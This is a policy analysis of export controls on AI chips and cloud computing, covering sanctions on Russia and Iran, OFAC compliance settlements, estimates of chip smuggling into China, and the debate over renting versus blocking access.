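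Emigration measurably damaged Russia's software industry. Johannes Wachs studied GitHub profiles and found that about 11 percent of Russian developers had listed a new country by November 2022. The following month, Russia's digital minister said that about 100,000 IT specialists, or roughly 10 percent, had left and not returned. They left more because of the war and conscription than because of cloud bans, so attributing all of Russia's later software problems to sanctions would overstate their effect.

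Russian companies found substitute AI models in China before the EU ban began. In February 2025, the Russian internet company Yandex said it had used the published weights of Alibaba's Qwen model as the starting point for training YandexGPT 5 Pro. The Russian bank T-Bank also built a model on Qwen. OpenAI and Anthropic already did not offer their services in Russia, so the EU ban cut off less access than its wording suggests. Yandex still needs AI chips to adapt and run such a model, and it can't get those by downloading Chinese models or pirating software.

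### Microsoft and Nayara

A service ban can affect companies outside the sanctioned country. Nayara Energy, an Indian company 49 percent owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, runs a refinery with about 8 percent of India's refining capacity. The EU put Nayara on its sanctions list on July 18, 2025. Four days later, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, and employees lost access to their Outlook email and Teams accounts.

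Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court. It argued that it had paid for the services in full, that Microsoft had locked it out of its own data, and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services on July 30, before the court ruled. By then, Nayara had moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider.

Microsoft suspended Nayara's services because the EU had listed the company, which forbids EU businesses to make money or economic resources available to it. The EU's separate ban on services to companies established in Russia didn't apply, because Nayara is Indian. Microsoft is American, but it has large European subsidiaries that must obey EU law. Because Microsoft supplied the service as a single global company, the EU listing stopped Nayara's email in Mumbai.

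Losing Microsoft's services, including email, for eight days was an expensive nuisance for Nayara, but its refinery kept running. Reuters attributed a cut in production around that time to shipowners and buyers who avoided the company after the listing. A longer suspension might have done more harm, especially if it had covered software that controlled operations or orders.

The case also gave other Indian companies a reason to keep copies of their data and a second supplier. As a result, American cloud providers may lose customers that have nothing to do with Russia.

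### How the embargo on Iran works

The American bans on Russia name the services they cover, while the embargo on Iran covers all services unless an exception or a license allows them. The embargo applies to American companies and to foreign companies they own or control. A provider therefore doesn't need to classify the work a customer wants to do. It generally can't rent a server to a customer in Tehran who wants to run an online shop, whether or not the server has AI chips.

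Providers enforce this mainly by location. They refuse connections from Iranian internet addresses, reject Iranian billing addresses, and compare names with OFAC's lists. In *403 Forbidden* (2018), Allison McDonald and colleagues tested which websites blocked visitors by country and found that Google blocked people in Iran and other sanctioned places from sites on its App Engine hosting service, even if the sites' owners had not asked it to.

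The main exception is for communication over the internet. It first covered personal messages and was broadened in September 2022, when Iran's government was restricting the internet during mass protests. OFAC added the broader version to its regulations in May 2024. According to *OFAC Iran FAQ 338*, the exception covers software and services for uses such as chat, email, social networking and blogging, along with certain cloud services that support them.

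OFAC has not defined those cloud services in detail for Iran. It has said that similar wording for Cuba includes virtual machines and infrastructure as a service, according to *OFAC Cuba FAQ 785* (2024), and a commentator there thought this had significant implications for Iran. If the same definition applies to Iran, an American provider could rent a virtual machine to an Iranian developer who runs a messaging app, but not to an Iranian bank that wants to train a model for approving loans.

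A hosted chatbot is harder to classify because it exchanges messages with a user, but no second person takes part. OFAC could reasonably allow a chatbot that translates or helps people find uncensored news, since that would serve the purpose of the exception. Including a model that writes software for an Iranian company would stretch the word "communication". Without clear guidance, a provider risks a penalty for serving Iranians, which it can avoid without legal risk by refusing them.

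The exception also weakens the main method of enforcement. OFAC allows companies to supply Iranians with virtual private networks, because people need them to get around censorship. The same networks make a user in Tehran appear to be in Frankfurt, so a provider that checks only internet addresses will let in some users from Iran.

The US embargo pushed many Iranian businesses toward domestic providers, which the state can control. The best known, ArvanCloud, probably gained customers this way. In June 2023, OFAC blocked it for helping the government build a national network that makes censorship easier. Iranian businesses can evidently get ordinary hosting without Amazon, but there is no comparable evidence that domestic providers can supply large clusters of modern AI chips.

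### What regulators expected of providers

OFAC can impose a civil penalty even if a company didn't know it was dealing with a sanctioned customer, whereas § 744.24 depends on knowledge. Three settlements show what OFAC and other agencies regard as a reasonable effort:

| Company | Main failures | Payment | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2020 | Screening missed addresses in Crimea, Iran and Syria, and some blocked persons | $134,523 | Better automatic screening, more staff and training |
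| SAP, 2021 | No location blocking on downloads; weak controls at cloud subsidiaries | More than $8 million | Location blocking, automatic customer screening, checks on resellers, audits for BIS |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Incomplete data on resellers' customers; missed owners and names in other scripts | About $3.3 million | Screening of customers and owners across its databases, tighter control of resellers |

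Amazon's case mainly concerned its shopping websites rather than its cloud business, but a cloud company collects much the same data. According to OFAC, Amazon's software failed to flag orders to Crimea if the customer spelled it "Krimea", and missed orders shipped to Iranian embassies in other countries. The transactions were mostly small and totaled about $269,000. The maximum penalty was more than $1 billion, but Amazon paid far less, partly because it reported the violations itself and OFAC did not consider them egregious.

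SAP's failure was more serious because the company had been warned for years. Internal audits from 2006 onward found that it did not check where people were when they downloaded its software. It began blocking Iranian IP addresses only in 2015. The Justice Department found that SAP and its resellers released software or updates to users in Iran more than 20,000 times between 2010 and 2017. Many of these releases went to front companies in other countries. SAP had also bought several American cloud companies and left their weak controls in place, which let about 2,360 people in Iran use their services.

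SAP reported its own violations and spent more than $27 million on fixing the problems, over three times what it paid the government. BIS also required it to audit its export compliance for three years. The penalty alone therefore understates what a violation costs a provider.

Microsoft sold much of its software through resellers, which didn't always identify the final customer. Its screening also failed to connect blocked companies with their subsidiaries and missed some names written in Cyrillic or Chinese characters. OFAC counted 1,339 apparent violations between 2012 and 2019, most of them involving blocked Russian companies or customers in Crimea. Some employees of Microsoft's Russian subsidiary deliberately evaded the checks, in one case by using a false name for a customer that Microsoft had already rejected.

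The compliance fixes expected of companies became more demanding from case to case. Better address matching would have prevented many of Amazon's violations, and blocking access by location would have stopped some of SAP's. Microsoft needed to know who owned its resellers' customers, which is also the hardest part of checking customers for AI computing. The $3.3 million penalty was trivial for Microsoft, whose annual revenue exceeded $200 billion. A large company's main worries in such a case are the investigation, the fixes and the risk of a worse result next time.

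### What carries over to AI computing

Location blocking is a sensible minimum for a company that rents out AI chips, and after the SAP settlement, providers will find it hard to defend leaving it out. But it will catch few of the Chinese customers BIS is concerned about. Iranian users are usually in Iran, while a Chinese technology company can rent chips through a subsidiary with real offices and employees in Singapore.

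Piracy is much less useful for getting around limits on AI cloud access than limits on software. A Russian factory can run a cracked design program on computers it already owns, and others can copy that program thousands of times. But nobody can copy computing time on an H100, so a company that loses 1,000 rented chips has to find 1,000 others. Losing access to AI computing therefore reduces what a company can do much faster than losing a program does. The exception is a company that has already trained its model and downloaded the weights, because it can run the model on far fewer chips than it needed for training.

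Only SAP can supply genuine SAP software, but hundreds of companies can rent out Nvidia chips, and many of them have no European or American business to protect. If only Western providers refused a customer, it could rent from one in the Gulf or Southeast Asia instead. BIS's controls on the supply of chips to those providers address this problem better than the EU's ban, because nearly all of them depend on Nvidia or its few competitors.

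Western companies' willingness to leave Russia is a poor guide to what data centers will do with Chinese tenants. SAP could leave Russia with little loss of revenue, because Russia and Ukraine together accounted for only about 1.5 percent of it before the war. DayOne, the data center operator in Johor, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a single customer, probably ByteDance, and would have to replace most of its business if it dropped that customer.

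Large tenants are also more likely to challenge a suspension in court. Nayara did so within a week over email and office software. A company that has reserved thousands of chips for five years has much more money at stake, and a Malaysian court might not accept an American rule as a reason to break the contract. Operators should therefore agree with customers in advance on when they may suspend service and how customers can retrieve their data. Returning the data and weights would be fair to the customer, but if training had gone far enough, it would also give the customer most of what BIS wanted to keep from it.

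## How access controls compare with controls on shipped chips

Officials can stop a chip at a border, but smugglers have still brought hundreds of thousands of restricted chips into China. An access control should therefore be judged by whether it works better than the chip ban has in practice.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines the results of two methods.

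One estimate of the number of chips diverted to China starts by adding up those that prosecutors and journalists say went missing from legitimate supply chains, about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It lowers this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then raises the figure, assuming that only about a quarter of diversion comes to light, and reaches a median of 530,000.

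The second method started from the resale market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. The researchers multiplied the likely number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might handle in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate was 700,000 chips.

The detection rate is largely a guess, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. Two of the known cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about 89 percent of the 282,000. Megaspeed's part is the difference between the at least 136,000 Nvidia chips it imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China.

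*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100 equivalents. These estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure and Epoch AI adapted CNAS's method of counting sellers. A single case can also change them substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro charges became public.

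The Supermicro case is the largest prosecution so far. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company and that most of the servers went on to China, although the indictment specifies only $510 million of servers arriving there, in April and May 2025. In another case, a plea deal with the Texas company Hao Global indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers worth $390 million.

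Smuggling is profitable enough that occasional prosecutions may not deter it. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year for export enforcement.

Small purchases are even harder to find. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington research group that studies illicit trade, identified 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million. The buyers often included the chips in large orders covering many products and vendors. C4ADS also found $13.4 million of Nvidia chips that traveled through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Both figures are minimums, because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named.

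### Where China's computing power comes from

ChinaTalk's estimate from April 2026 is the most detailed public breakdown by source:

| Source | H100 equivalents | 90 percent range | Share (rounded) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16 percent | Chipmakers' sales |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million | 16 percent | Known cases and a simulation |
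| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32 percent | Companies' shipments |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 37 percent | Reported projects and a simulation |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million | | |

About 400,000 of the 460,000 legally imported H100 equivalents arrived after the first controls in October 2022. Nvidia and AMD had designed weaker chips to fit under each new limit, and these imports included about 1.5 million H20s. Badly chosen thresholds let in nearly as much computing power as smugglers did. The legal imports may add more capacity for serving models than the H100-equivalent count suggests, because the H20 does that much better than its peak speed implies.

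The figure of 904,000 Chinese chips overstates what Chinese factories can make, because Huawei supplied about 700,000 of them and some Huawei chips contain parts that TSMC made for a suspected front company.

The Institute for Progress attributes a fifth of its larger total of 4.6 million H100 equivalents to smuggling, Hindustan Times reported. That would be about 900,000. The institute expects US-designed chips to provide about 65 percent of China's computing power in 2027, according to ServerNews. The corresponding share in ChinaTalk's breakdown is 68 percent.

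The chip ban has kept Chinese ownership low. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies owned. Including smuggled chips would add roughly 3 percentage points.

### The controls side by side

The table rates each control on the technology in use today:

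| Control on | Who can see a breach? | Can anyone withdraw access? | How soon does it hurt? | How easy is a substitute? | Who bears most of the cost? | Whose help does Washington need? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped chips | Investigators, usually late | No | Years | Hard, except by smuggling | Chipmakers, BIS | Transit countries, countries that make chip tools |
| Rented computing | The operator, if it checks ownership | Yes, the operator | Weeks to months | Hard | Foreign data centers and their Chinese customers | Host countries |
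| EDA | The seller | Yes, when keys expire | Months to years | Moderate | Three EDA companies | Very little |
| Firmware | The chipmaker can see location, not use | No | Years | Easy | Chipmakers, all chip owners | Very little |
| Toolkits | Almost nobody | No | Years | Easy | Programmers everywhere | Nearly every country |
| Model access | The developer, often late | Yes, the developer | Days to months | Easy for most uses | Developers, honest customers | Very little |

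Breaches of some controls are easier to detect than breaches of others. A toolkit's maker usually cannot tell when someone has copied it. Smuggled chips leave traces in customs records and dealers' advertisements, but investigators tend to find these traces long after delivery. A data center operator can see every account but may not discover who owns the customer, and BIS learns only what the operator reports. An EDA seller can identify a restricted customer from its requests for keys, as Cadence could have done years earlier. A location check in firmware can show that a chip has moved but not who is using it. Anthropic found the fraudulent accounts used for distillation only after they had collected millions of answers.

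**Withdrawing access.** A cloud operator can disconnect a server in minutes, and a model developer can close an account just as quickly, but the US government has to persuade or compel them to do it. A company that sells electronic design automation (EDA) software must wait for a license key to expire, while chips and copies of CUDA keep working without renewed permission.

The controls differ in how quickly they take effect. A ban on chip sales leaves the chips already in China running, and owners typically replace them every three or four years. Losing access to rented chips stops work immediately, but the November rule gives existing operators 90 days, and a delayed training run may not affect a product for months. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation would take effect sooner, because it disrupts the final stages of training for interim releases. Limits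 on rented computing mainly affect the long training runs for flagship models. Design tools stop working when their keys expire, while old firmware and toolkits can be used with existing chips for years.

The controls differ in how easily users can find substitutes. A company that loses its rented chips can look for another provider. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told Hindustan Times that middlemen might lease computing power in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. But the middlemen would need advanced chips too, and Chinese chips are scarce. Old copies and Chinese tools can replace some chip design software, particularly for established manufacturing processes. Substitution is easier for firmware and toolkits because the user can keep the old version. Chinese open models can replace American ones for most ordinary work, though a company that wants to distill the strongest American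 model has no equal alternative.

The controls burden different groups. Chipmakers lose sales under the chip ban, and BIS pays for inspections. The rental rule shifts much of the expense to foreign data centers, their lenders and harmless Chinese tenants. A control on chip design software (EDA) costs three companies revenue in a large market. Firmware controls add security risks for every chip owner, including those nobody suspects, and identity checks for toolkits would inconvenience programmers worldwide. Model developers pay for monitoring and lose sales, and their honest customers have to go through the checks.

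The controls differ in how much they depend on other governments. The United States can order Nvidia not to sell chips to China, but it needs Malaysia or Singapore to investigate a diverted shipment, and the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking tools. To control cloud rentals, it needs the host country to inspect customer records. It can control chip design software, firmware and the leading closed models almost alone, because nearly all the suppliers are subject to US law. A control on toolkits would fail if one country allowed a public copy.

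Controls on rented computing compare well with controls on shipped chips, but they depend on the chip ban, because BIS's main threat to a foreign data center is to withhold future chips. Blocking rentals also gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy smuggled chips, so BIS will need better enforcement against smuggling to get the full benefit. When Washington stopped H20 sales between April and July 2025, more than $1 billion of restricted chips reached China's gray market, according to a Financial Times report that Epoch AI used.

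### The case for leaving rental open

In RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued that renting gives Washington more control than selling. The provider can end the service if the threat grows, and every renewal is a chance to bargain. American companies also earn money both from selling the chip to a cloud company and from renting it out. Tan added that open access may let US intelligence agencies observe Chinese developers, and that closing it could speed up the development of China's chip industry.

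The November 2026 rule has partly settled the question for data centers abroad. The arguments still matter for deciding how many licenses BIS should grant and whether Chinese companies should be able to keep renting computing power in Virginia.

The claim that providers can end access quickly is largely right for American companies. Oracle cancelled its lease to Tencent after officials merely expressed concern. Egan and Heim's examples were Amazon and Microsoft, but a foreign operator such as DayOne, which depends on one large tenant, has far more to lose than either company by ending a contract.

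Tan also warned that Washington can use this lever only once, so using it early gives up bargaining power for later. But waiting doesn't preserve that power, because Beijing is already pushing companies toward domestic chips, and threatening to cut off a product gives Washington little leverage once China no longer wants it. After Washington lifted its H20 restrictions in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip.

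A late cutoff also can't take back a trained model. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs. The labs could only have rented or smuggled those chips. Being unable to take back a model matters most if the danger is a specific ability, such as finding ways into foreign computer networks, since one copy of a capable model would be enough. It matters less in a commercial race, where past training loses value within a year or so because developers have to keep producing better models. They also need computing power to serve the models they have.

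Little public evidence shows that Washington has made much use of the visibility cloud services offer. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, but providers generally say they don't monitor customers' work. King knew of no provider that tells the government how much computing power Chinese customers rent. Intelligence agencies may know more than they disclose, but Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centers outside the United States because Washington can collect less there.

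The November rule may have given BIS more information about data centers' customers by making suppliers ask about them. If BIS refuses every license, though, those customers may move to smuggled or Chinese chips, and BIS will know even less about them. Anyone who values this information should favor licenses with strict reporting over either a complete ban or unrestricted access.

Revenue is a weak reason for open access while chips are scarce. Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips and computing services in 2027. That is less than 1 percent of Nvidia's annual revenue at its recent rate. Alibaba had planned to spend even more overseas. But Nvidia can sell many of these chips to other buyers while supply is short. Losing the Chinese orders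 would be much more serious if supply caught up with demand.

The strongest reason for blocking cloud access is that rental undermines the chip ban. Forbidding ByteDance to buy a Blackwell chip makes little sense if it can rent thousands. In an April analysis, ChinaTalk doubted that rented chips were useful for large training runs, because of delays in sending data between China and the data centers. In its November model, it treated large rented clusters as suitable. The later view is more plausible, because the chips need fast connections to one another, not to the engineers supervising them.

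Open rental doesn't defeat every purpose of the ban, because it does more to help Chinese AI developers than to put American chips into Chinese weapons. At least 11 state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through foreign cloud services, which are good enough for training models or analyzing intelligence. But Tan notes that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions may need chips on hand.

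### Whether controls speed up substitution

Some of the best evidence comes from controls that the United States imposed on exports to China in 2007. They covered goods as varied as jet engines, hydraulic fluids and ball bearings. BIS had dropped several items from its proposed list after public comments, so Xueyue Liu, Yu Liu, Alexey Makarin and Jaya Wen could compare controlled goods with similar ones that had been dropped. Their working paper, described in Forbes India's *How US trade sanctions fueled China's innovation surge*, found that the controls increased research and patenting in China.

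This is stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but BIS didn't choose the dropped items at random. American manufacturers had lobbied for some of them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A patent also doesn't show that a company can make the product cheaply or in large numbers, which is China's main difficulty with AI chips.

The November rule has shifted demand. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba is shifting money to its chip unit, T-Head, and ByteDance plans to spend more on its own chips while still buying from Huawei and Cambricon. All three are waiting to see how strictly BIS enforces the rule before settling on an amount. Freedom Bunker also reported expectations that Chinese cloud companies' total AI investment will grow more slowly because domestic factories can't meet the demand.

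Investors had been moving toward companies that target supply-chain chokepoints for years. Morgan Stanley examined 229 listings on Shanghai's technology-focused Star Market and found that the share aimed at these chokepoints doubled between 2022 and 2026 (Hale, 2026, *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*). The count can't separate the effect of American controls from that of Chinese subsidies.

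Huawei's production of AI chips remains far behind that of US companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and 4 million in 2027. Even with that growth, its output would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's total computing power to 2 percent. In June 2026 testimony, David Feith cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s that year, compared with 6.89 million for the United States.

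These percentages compare Huawei with Nvidia, which is also growing very quickly. Under CFR's assumptions, Huawei would still be making five times as many chips in two years. A military laboratory that needs 5,000 chips would benefit from that growth even if China as a whole fell further behind.

Memory is a major obstacle. The Chinese company CXMT has started making HBM3, a fast memory for AI chips that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, Hindustan Times reported. Design is advancing faster. The Institute for Progress had written that Huawei did not plan to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. Huawei has since moved the release of what seems to be that chip, the Ascend 960DT, up to the first quarter. An earlier release won't help much if Huawei can't get enough memory to build the chip in quantity.

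American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment are one reason Chinese chip factories can't expand faster. Restrictions on selling or renting chips to Chinese companies encourage them to replace American technology, but the equipment controls make that harder. If the equipment controls weakened, blocking chip rentals could help Huawei much more than it would now.

Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, argues that the controls led Chinese firms to build their own chips, software and networking products, which they would otherwise have bought. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) similarly recommends letting American companies sell into the Chinese market. The argument has some force, because a company won't want to depend on a supplier that Washington might soon cut off.

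But Beijing had chosen to replace foreign chips with domestic ones long before the AI chip controls. Defence24's *Why have US chip export controls failed?* notes that China's national chip fund raised $22 billion in 2014, $29 billion in 2019 and $47.5 billion in 2024. These figures are consistent with the controls accelerating an existing policy. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reports that Beijing more recently told data center operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. Castro himself acknowledges that Chinese agencies have opposed a return to American suppliers even when Washington eased its restrictions. Open access might slow substitution somewhat but would not stop it.

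Using American chips also does not guarantee lasting dependence. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* gives the example of Google, which relied on Nvidia for early AI breakthroughs and now trains its Gemini models on its own chips. Google switched without political pressure, but it had years of experience in chip design and could have TSMC make its chips. Chinese companies have a stronger motive to switch but much less manufacturing capacity.

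Software is easier to replace because one company's work can help all the others. On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, so other developers no longer have to solve the same problems themselves. It also released two hours of data comparing the Ascend with a Blackwell system, but the test was narrow because 97 percent of the input had already been processed and the results could be reused. Chinese EDA tools are further from replacing foreign ones. Controls on toolkits are therefore likely to lose their value sooner than controls on EDA or on rented computing.

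Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead. Rhodium Group's two scenarios show how much the delay might be worth. They compare the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms:

| Policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
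|---|---|---|---|
| A bargain that lets Chinese firms rent through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement on rental and smuggling, with no more H200 licenses | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If the critics are right that Chinese production would grow quickly under strict enforcement and slowly under a bargain, the United States would have five times as much computing power as China in 2030 under either policy. Strict enforcement would give it a much larger lead in 2027, but would leave China with a stronger chip industry at the start of the 2030s. The choice therefore depends partly on how soon AI can build its own successors with little human help. If that happens within a few years, as Anthropic expects, the early lead could be decisive. If AI's effects are gradual, as Jensen Huang argues, China's later independence from American chips may matter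 more.
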